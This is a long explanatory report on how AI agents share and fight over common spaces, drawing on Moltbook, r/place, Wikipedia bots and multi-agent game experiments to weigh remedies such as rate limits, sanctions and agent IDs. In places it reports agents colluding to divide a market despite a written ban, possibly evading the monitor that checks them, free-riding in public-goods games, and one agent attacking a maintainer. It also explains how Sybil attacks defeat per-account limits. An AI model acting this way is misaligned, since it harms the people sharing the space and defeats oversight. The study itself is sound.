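Akkil and colleagues at least knew that no outsider was directing their agents. That was much less clear on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents where TomWikiAssist later wrote about its dispute with Wikipedia's editors. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and attracted worldwide attention within days. Its agents seemed to have become conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, invented a secret language and declared humanity obsolete.

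In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs of human direction in the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents typically ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a regular schedule, often every four hours. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its posts less regular. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting alone and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

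Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, about 27% fell into the first group and 37% into the second, with the rest in between. Li then traced each of six famous stories to the first account that posted about it.

| Story | Timing of the first account's posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | In between |
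| Secret language | Too few posts to tell |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Too few posts to tell |

Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral content, but the table alone is weak support for this because only four of the stories came from accounts that Li could classify. If about 27% of accounts were acting alone, there is a 29% chance (0.735⁴) that four randomly chosen accounts would include none of them.

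Moltbook's shutdown of about 44 hours provided another test of Li's method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. About 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This supports the method only if the calculation left out the shutdown, because a long gap makes any schedule look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown, with gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours, would score 1.33.

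The phrase "my human" looked like a custom among agents, but it came at least partly from Moltbook's designers. Before the shutdown, 17% of posts used such language. The site's instructions to agents suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

The evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. The security firm Wiz had found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media reported that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

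Agents on Moltbook showed little sign of forming relationships. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented back about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. The four flooding accounts may have lowered this figure, since few authors reply to spam. Li's data cover only about the first ten days, which may be too short a time for alliances to form.

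One person with many accounts could still influence agents that act alone. Suppose 100 agents are evenly split between two options, and someone adds 20 accounts that all support the first. The first option now leads by 20 out of 120, so m = 0.17. With a majority force of 3, the next agent to choose picks it 73% of the time instead of 50%, and the lead grows. The group would end up almost unanimous, even though one person controlled only a sixth of the accounts. De Marzo and colleagues did not test this, and agents on a forum see a selection of posts, not everyone's choices.

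## Which findings about people carry over to AI agents?

The best evidence about how strangers share a space comes from people, but AI agents differ from people in ways that could change the results. For example, agents don't get bored, and anyone can copy them. Some of these differences strengthen findings about people, others weaken them, and a few reverse them.

### Speed and stamina

On r/place in 2017, players placed about 16.6 million pixels in 72 hours, or 230,000 an hour. The five-minute timer let an account place 12 pixels an hour. The number of accounts that could have matched the whole crowd by never taking a break is therefore

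230,000 / 12 ≈ 19,200

1.17 million accounts actually took part, and the average one used 14 of its 864 possible turns. If every account had faced the 20-minute wait that some users reported, according to *Two Ways of Understanding Social Dynamics* (2022), the estimate would be about 77,000 accounts.

Among people, the larger group usually wins, but a smaller group of AI agents could win by working without pause and making more writes. In a typical long conflict on r/place, the winning side had 423 players who placed about two pixels each over 4.6 hours, or roughly 900 in total. About 16 accounts that never paused could have placed as many.

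Daily lulls and exhaustion also limit conflict between people, but they limit agents less because agents don't tire. Wu and Silva found that activity on r/place peaked each day during the evening in the Americas. On Wikipedia, many arguments ended because editors were exhausted, but the bots CyberBot II and AnomieBOT kept reverting each other until people complained. An AI agent might notice that it is stuck in a loop and stop, but otherwise it can continue until its operator steps in or the money runs out.

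Accidental overwrites carry over fully, because agents, like people, leave a long gap between reading and writing.

### What a write costs

People spend their own time making writes, while an agent's operator pays for them with money. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 a session. One person can pay for all of those sessions, but filling 2,000 volunteer shifts takes many willing people.

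This weakens the advantage Wikipedia's defenders get from being able to undo damage quickly. Editors can still remove an obvious insult with a click, but they have to check a plausible claim before deciding whether to remove it. Suppose an agent can write a subtly wrong paragraph for ten cents, and an editor needs ten minutes to check it. A hundred such paragraphs would cost the operator $10 and take editors almost 17 hours to check. Other agents could do the checking, but they may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the text.

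### Copying and the Sybil attack

A rule that gives each account one write every five minutes limits a person's influence only if accounts are scarce. In 2017 Reddit let only existing accounts place pixels, and most of those accounts needed someone's attention for every pixel. An operator with one working AI agent can start a thousand more with the same instructions, and none of them needs constant attention.

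Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why a system can't easily tell many participants from one participant with many accounts. Over a network, it receives only messages. To check that two accounts belong to different participants, it has to set a task that one participant could not complete for both. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to complete. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore complete it for ρ accounts.

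If the test is a puzzle that takes an old laptop one minute, an attacker with 5,000 times as much computing power can solve 5,000 puzzles in that minute and open 5,000 accounts. If the system tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can open any number of accounts by using the same computers for one after another. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once an attacker has enough accepted accounts, because those accounts can vouch for any number of others.

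Douceur concluded that large systems need a trusted authority to verify identities. Without one, all participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to be tested at the same time, which is unrealistic. Websites have often relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. These made human attention the scarce resource, but they stop working once agents can solve them.

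Copying agents therefore weakens every human institution that sets limits per account, including votes, pixel timers and limits on reverts. It also removes the need to recruit, which took a lot of effort on r/place, but large groups are still hard to coordinate. Big coalitions on r/place wasted more of their writes, and Cursor's first swarm of 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

### Reputation and memory

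Wikipedia's escalating penalties work partly because people value an account with a long record. What an AI agent's record should be attached to is less clear. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats each chat session as a separate instance, and even regenerating a reply creates a new one. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives every copy of an agent its own identity because copies diverge over time. Blocking one copy does not stop the others, so warnings and blocks are weaker unless they affect the operator.

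In another respect, records are more useful for AI agents than for people. One person's vandalism is little help in predicting what a stranger will do, but copies of an agent with the same instructions are likely to behave alike, so an incident involving one copy is a reason to watch the rest.

Agents also differ from people in what they remember. The *Mona Lisa* group could keep its agreement with the Swiss because its members remembered it and had drawn it on a blueprint. An agent that starts each session without a record of past agreements is like a new Wikipedia editor who hasn't read the talk page. Yasseri and colleagues suspected that such newcomers kept restarting old edit wars, and agents without records could make that problem worse.

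Written records can make up for this. Cursor's agents recorded their design decisions in shared documents, and Jones and Hauert's agents kept using invented names after the original text was gone. Findings about treaties and grudges should therefore apply better to agents whose software gives them a lasting record.

### Personal stake and obedience

New Wikipedia editors often left after someone reverted their work. Reverts need not discourage an agent, because its operator decides whether it continues. The agent that attacked Shambaugh kept proposing changes to other projects. The finding still matters for the people who share a space with agents, since they can leave.

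A skipper who depends on a fishery has the same reason to protect it every season. An agent's goals depend heavily on its instructions, and in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, one sentence about the goal stopped most of the pointless payments. So there is less reason to expect agents to develop the restraint that people who live off a resource sometimes show. Penalties also need a different target, because agents are not legal entities and a lawsuit has to be against a person or company (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

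Central direction has a greater advantage among agents than among people because agents obey their operators. A streamer on r/place could only ask viewers to paint, while an operator can assign a task to every agent in a swarm. But obedience also weakens agreements between agents, because an operator can overrule a compromise or restart an agent with no record of it. An agreement with the operator is more useful because it can cover every copy of an agent at once. Wikipedia's longest argument over Mathbot ended this way, through negotiation between the bots' owners.

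### Similar agents agree easily and collide often

People bring different experiences to a shared space, whereas thousands of agents may run on the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects coordination. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would earn a reward for matching the answer of another participant they couldn't communicate with, and some would earn one for giving a different answer from that participant. The table shows how often two answers matched.

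| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Try to match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Try to differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models were much better than people at finding a common answer. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, but they chose it 78.8% of the time when they had to match each other's answers. They were worse at avoiding each other. Their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure, but copies of a model could choose the same obscure answer.

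Two participants can avoid making the same choice by choosing at random or by thinking differently. If both pick a month at random, they match one time in 12, but identical programs that always give the same answer to the same question match every time. Ballestero and colleagues found that models were better at making different choices when told to write a long list and pick from it at random. Telling them that the other participant was an identical copy made little difference on average.

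The results varied between models. When trying to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time. Models trained to reason step by step generally did better, so newer models may collide less. The copies also received identical prompts, while agents doing real work have different tasks and histories.

Even modest matching rates produce many duplicate choices in a large group. A group of twenty has 190 pairs. If its members tried to choose different files and matched at the rates in the table, about 51 pairs would choose the same file in a group of copies of one model, compared with 17 in a group of different models and eight in a group of people. Carlini's 16 agents had this kind of problem when they all fixed the same bug in their compiler.

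Evidence from real codebases is less clear. Pull requests from different kinds of agents conflicted about twice as often as those from the same kind. This doesn't show that different kinds of agents choose the same files more often, because Git merges identical changes without a conflict, and projects that use several kinds of agents may be unlike other projects.

Agents that reason alike can also crowd into the same trade. Suppose the smart contract from the sandwich attack example again holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000. The token is worth $1.21 elsewhere but starts at $1 here. One agent calculates that buying $100 worth will raise the price to $1.21, and it gains $10. If ten copies make the same calculation at once and each spends $100 without setting a maximum price, the price rises to $4. Together they pay $1,000 for tokens worth $605 elsewhere.

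Researchers study this kind of crowding with the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. If they all use the same method to predict attendance and it leads them to expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar fills up. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

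### When agents make the same mistake

Errors are correlated when one agent is more likely to be wrong if another is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
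|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer will also appear to make the same mistake. The study did not test people on these questions, so the results don't show that models share more errors than people do.

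Later studies also found that language models tend to err in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction.

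Correlation limits what a community gains from extra participants. If N agents have errors with correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of a small model and 0.4 between different small models. The formula then gives these results:

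| Agents | Copies of one model (ρ = 0.7) | Different models (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

In the experiments, increasing the group from five copies to 40 did not make it more accurate. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to a late stage of training that steers models towards preferred answers. In one pair of otherwise similar models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Their questions were about common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation.

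*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so using models from different companies is only weak evidence that their errors are independent.

Agreement among agents running the same model is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because the agents tend to make the same errors. Wikipedia treats independent reverts by several editors as some evidence of consensus, but ten copies of one model making the same revert may be little more evidence than one copy making it. Shared errors also make review less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. *Risk Analysis Techniques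 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious or unusual input can make every agent on the same model fail together, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability.

### Linking agents to someone responsible

Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents in response to fake accounts, weak reputations and operators who can't be reached. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested linking an agent's actions to its user, its developer and its deployer, the company that runs it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues then suggested that an ID might contain a unique code for each instance, along with information such as safety documents, past incidents and any agents that created the instance or that it created.

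Suppose an agent floods several discussion sites with spam. Each site receives the agent's requests with an ID attached and reports the problem to the deployer. The deployer sees several complaints about one ID, shuts the agent down and tells its user. If the agent has created others to do the same work, their IDs link them to the original. Digital signatures would make it harder for an attacker to invent an ID or use someone else's.

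An ID for each instance does not stop a Sybil attack, because one person can run thousands of instances. To stop one, someone must link the agents to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to registering a car. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal the owner only when the law required it, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

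The main objection to agent IDs is privacy. An agent's activity and timestamps could reveal its user even without a name, and governments or hackers could obtain the records that link IDs to people. Losing anonymity could also endanger users and discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues respond that different parties could see different parts of an ID, and that services should require an ID mainly for consequential actions, such as making large payments or contacting people. These measures would reduce the exposure, but users would still have to trust whoever holds the records.

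IDs could also exclude people who run agents on their own computers, because they have no deployer to issue one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest issuing IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. Giving an ID to anyone who asks would keep access open, but it would also let an attacker get thousands of them.

They also suggest that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps at a lower rate. An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, or use up a limit shared by all unidentified traffic and so shut out honest anonymous users. This makes it hard for a service to stay open, allow anonymity and prevent Sybil attacks at the same time.

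Companies and governments are starting to act on some of these ideas. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now offers a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The US standards agency NIST has outlined a project on agent identity (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*), and Galluzzo reports more than 600 formal responses (2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). A US bill introduced in July would make AI crawlers disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*). But *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents.

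### What carries over, what does not and what is untested

**Carries over**

- Actors overwrite each other by accident when they leave a long gap between reading and writing.
- Larger groups waste more effort on coordination, although good tools reduce the waste.
- In a contest over the same items, an advantage in well-aimed writes matters, whoever makes them.
- Actors can exhaust a shared resource even when doing so hurts them all.
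- Shared records of claims and decisions help a group work together.

**Does not carry over**

- The number of accounts is no longer even a rough guide to the number of people or interests involved.
- Boredom, sleep and exhaustion do not bring conflicts between agents to an end.
- Agreement among many participants is much weaker evidence when they run on the same or similar models.
- Blocking an account does little to deter an operator who can replace it cheaply.

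**Untested**

- Above all, nobody has run a controlled study of a large open population of capable AI agents with opposed goals and the power to undo each other's work. Coding swarms have one operator, trading bots follow fixed rules, Emergence World had ten agents to a town, and people could direct the agents on Moltbook.
- It is unknown whether agents with different owners would keep a treaty when breaking it paid.
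- Researchers have not measured whether gradually tougher penalties change how agents behave or how operators instruct them.
- Mixing models reduces shared errors in tests, but it may not reduce fighting over a shared space.

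## Which ways of governing a shared space have held up?

People shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals long before they shared codebases. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities whose resource had lasted shared some general features, though their specific rules differed. The book sets out these features as eight design principles. It challenged the assumption, held by many scholars until the 1980s, that the users of such a resource could not organise themselves to protect it. Those scholars had recommended government control or private ownership instead.

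### Ostrom's principles in 77 cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, rated how strongly 91 later studies supported the principles, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from the nine purely theoretical studies, which averaged 2.33, while every type of empirical study averaged at least 3.5.

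The team also recorded whether each of 77 cases succeeded and which principles it met. They split three principles in two, so the table has 11 rows. The totals differ because many studies did not mention every principle.

| Principle in plain words | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
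| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Members benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
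| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups belong to larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Accountable monitors had the strongest support. In one Nepalese forest, households paid two guards and supervised them. In another, the local authorities paid the guards and residents had no say, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study. Graduated sanctions had only moderate support, partly because communities may never use the penalties they adopt. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had such penalties, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

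These are correlations, and communities that meet one principle probably tend to meet others too. The condition of a resource can also affect how people govern it. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

The principle of clear boundaries drew the most criticism. Some scholars consider it too rigid for cases like the Sahel, where herders share overlapping areas and negotiate access as they go. The problem is more basic online, where a community can't tell who its members are if one operator can open a thousand accounts.

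### Do AI agents punish free-riders?

Whoever imposes a penalty often gives something up to do so. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would make that sacrifice. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool, which software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared a pool, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, although the group gained 0.6.

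Each round, agents first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. Everyone had another 20 tokens, which agents in the first group could use to reward or punish others. For each token they spent, they could either give another agent one token or take three away.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
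|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
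| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. All five contributed less than the four ordinary models. o1-mini's recorded reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

The payoffs also show what punishment cost. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If agents contribute c tokens on average and spend p on punishment, the average payoff is

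40 + 0.6c − 4p

GPT-4o never punished, so the formula gives 48.2, almost exactly what it earned. Llama contributed five more tokens but earned less, which implies it spent about 1.1 tokens a round on punishment. The o3-mini agents with high reasoning spent about 2.6 and ended up with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini only once each, and all the models they tested are now old. The agents also chose their own groups, so the experiment does not show whether the threat of punishment raised contributions.

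Punishment can evidently increase cooperation among AI agents, but a designer can't count on it. Two newer studies compared games with and without punishment, with conflicting results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents played ten rounds, and punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), punishment raised final contributions in every repeated run. In one pair of runs, contributions fell from 46% of the maximum to zero without punishment, but rose from 49% to 56% with it and stayed there after the agents had stopped punishing.

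### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Newer models may free-ride whether or not they reason first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfish choices hurt the group. In games played only once, the five newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, including one that answered without reasoning step by step.

The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. In one game, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting is always better for the individual. The players can then sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points. With the contract, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is always better.

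A mediator can have a similar effect. Players may let it choose for them under a rule it announces in advance. It cooperates if both players have delegated and defects if only one has. A player who stays out can then earn at most 1, while two players who delegate earn 2 each.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more.

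| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with each partner's record shown | 32% | not measured |
| The same, with the records of partners' past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did worst of the arrangements. Agents defected against most partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record. This matters for open populations, where agents often meet strangers and can judge them by little except their record.

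Contracts and mediators did better partly because the software enforced them perfectly and at no cost. In a real shared space, somebody would have to collect the payment from any agent that defected. The games also had only two or three players, and each combination of models played three times.

### A written ban and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that agents only read with one that software enforced. Two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. They could raise profits by dividing the market, so that each firm dominated one product. The researchers ran 90 games without a rule, 90 with a ban on collusion written into the agents' prompts, and 90 with enforcement.

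The enforcement software monitored each firm's output and market share for signs of a divided market. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could earn back their good standing.

| Condition | Games with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 45 of 90 |
| Written ban | 40 of 90 |
| Enforced penalties | 5 of 90 |

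The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

The design follows a simple condition for deterrence. If p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty and G is what the violation gains, a selfish agent has no reason to break the rule when

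pS ≥ G

If collusion earns an extra $100 and the software catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least $400 to cancel the expected gain. The penalty can be smaller if the software catches more cases.

The enforced condition involved 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so agents often broke the rule before they changed course, and keeping them in line took continued enforcement. The researchers also measured collusion by much the same signs that the software used to detect it, so agents may have found ways to collude that both would miss. The two firms had fixed identities and profits to lose, unlike an operator who can open another account.

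### Laws that agents pass themselves

Ostrom's principles favour rules that members can change. Rehm ran a fishing game in which some groups could write laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the game and pass them by majority vote. When the lake was stable, 30 of 40 such groups lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 21 of 40 groups without laws. With a correction for multiple comparisons, this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the lake shrank moderately, two of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, as did two of the 40 without.

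When the lake shrank further and could no longer feed all five agents, only one of the 40 lawmaking groups succeeded. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but across all the games they passed only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named the member who would go. Rehm then put one expulsion law to many separate votes. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect. The wording of a ballot can therefore determine which laws a group of agents passes.

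A starting treasury of 100 units raised the number of successful groups on this lake from 1 to 11 out of 40, and ten of them kept all five members. When one agent could pass laws on its own, six groups succeeded. Extra resources helped more than extra authority, but the difference is uncertain with so few groups.

Agents may also avoid rules that require a sacrifice from whoever enforces them. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that wrote their own constitutions were reluctant to let members punish each other. They preferred penalties from an administrator, but the simulation had no administrator, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to obey. An automated search for good rules, however, settled on having agents punish each other at a loss to themselves.

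Voting can help even without detailed laws. Gupta and colleagues tested language model agents that shared a fishery and could vote on a common norm, copy successful neighbours or do both. Out of a maximum of 50 rounds, groups lasted an average of 27 with only voting, 18 with only copying and 16 with neither. The voting results varied widely by model, with GPT-4o groups lasting 17 rounds and the others 32.

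### Negotiation, mediation or a formula

Voting suits groups of several members, but two agents with opposed goals need another way to settle a dispute. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents control of the same generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to keep costs down, and the other's was to save fuel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies. They either negotiated directly, worked through a third AI agent that proposed compromises, or sent proposals to a program that averaged them using a fixed formula.

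The formula gave more weight to an agent that moved towards the other side. If an agent's first proposal was 10 units from the latest compromise and its new one was 5 units away, its weight doubled. The table shows how well each agent did over 20 trials, on a scale from 0 (its worst possible result) to 1 (its best).

| Method | Cost agent | Emergency agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
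| AI mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made results steadier and fairer but less efficient. The averages support the loss of efficiency, since both agents did better under direct negotiation than under the formula. They support the fairness claim less well, because the gap between the two agents was widest with the mediator. Direct negotiation may have favoured different agents in different trials, which would look balanced on average.

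The test was also easy. Both agents used the same model, all 20 trials concerned the same hour on the same grid, and the agents had a tool that moved them towards a compromise. Agents whose owners had told them never to give way might not have agreed at all.

### Nine remedies compared

The table combines these experiments with the evidence from wikis, canvases, games, markets and codebases.

| Remedy | Main use | Where it worked | Where it fell short | What it depends on | Do AI agents meet the condition? |
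|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Disagreement, overuse | r/place in 2017, as a check on devoted individuals | One Million Checkboxes, where bots used many addresses | Knowing which accounts belong together | Only if a host can link accounts to operators |
| Cheap undo | Accidents, vandalism | Wikipedia | Plausible errors, sent emails | Reversible changes and someone who notices damage | For most files, but not for many live systems |
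| Ownership of areas | Accidents | Separate files for each proof, locks on single tasks | Cursor's single shared lock | Work that divides cleanly | Often in a swarm; elsewhere a host must enforce it |
| Approval and named operators | Faulty agents, disagreement | Wikipedia's bots | Unapproved agents on Wikipedia, the anonymous matplotlib agent | Operators who apply and can be reached | Only if their operators cooperate |
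| Graduated sanctions | Disagreement, overuse | Many village commons, the simulated market | Penalties that existed only on paper | Detection, and an offender with something to lose | Only if the penalty reaches the operator |
| Neutral arbiter | Disagreement | Cursor's merge agent, CoopEval's mediators | Wikipedia's Spanish edition, which closed its committee | Authority over both sides | Yes in a swarm; uncertain between owners |
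| Prices | Overuse | Base, where spam fell over several months | Periods when each write could earn more | A charge that nobody can avoid | Yes, if the host charges for every write |
| Pauses | Runaway accidents | Probably the 2010 crash | A refusal string that an operator disabled | A switch outside the agent's control | Yes, if the host holds the switch |
| Rules made by members | Disagreement, overuse | Many village commons | Rehm's shrinking lakes | Members who live with the results, and someone to enforce the rules | Doubtful, especially if one operator holds many votes |

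Remedies for accidents transfer best to AI agents, because nobody gains from an accident and everyone has a reason to help prevent it. Agents can divide the work by file or task, check whether a file has changed before saving, and keep old versions in case those precautions fail. A host should also pause activity when damage spreads faster than people can respond. None of this requires knowing who owns an agent.

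When agents disagree, somebody has to decide whose version stands. A swarm's operator can appoint an arbiter and make its decisions final. In an open population, only the host of the space can do this, because it controls which writes go through. Rate limits and easy undo allow more time for a decision but can't replace it.

Preventing overuse requires a limit on total use, which per-account limits can't guarantee if operators can open more accounts. A price per request works regardless of how many accounts an operator has, but it has to rise when requests become more valuable, and it favours whoever has the most money. A community that wants to share the resource more evenly can give each verified operator a quota, but then it has to prevent one operator from registering as several.

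### The case against heavy enforcement

Strict enforcement also punishes innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 newcomers are vandals, and a filter catches 90% of vandals but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 45 vandals and about 48 innocent newcomers. If a flag leads to an immediate ban, more than half of those banned have done nothing wrong.

Graduated sanctions reduce this risk. If the first flag brings only a warning and the second a ban, about 40 vandals and two innocent newcomers are banned. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent. But someone whose ordinary writing resembles a chatbot's may be flagged every time, so people also need a way to appeal.

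Penalties can also fall on the people who keep order. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which some cooperators reward or punish their neighbours. When a central authority penalised these enforcers as well as the free-riders, cooperation collapsed because the authority had removed those who kept free-riding in check. The same could happen on a wiki that automatically blocked everyone involved in a dispute, including the editors removing vandalism.

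Some communities barely need penalties. Cox and colleagues quote research on villages in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend time reaching agreement over water. The village that managed its water best also cooperated through shared labour, churches and savings clubs. Strict rules can also block useful work. Cursor's swarm came to a halt because Cursor required error-free code.

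These objections are strongest where people have ties to each other and can be discouraged by unfair treatment, and weaker for an agent whose operator ignores complaints. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that AI agents edit, treats sanctions on such agents as containment. A lower rate limit reduces the damage an agent can do even if the agent forgets warnings and its operator never reads them. A host can therefore slow or suspend an unresponsive agent quickly, as long as a person can get a mistaken decision reversed.
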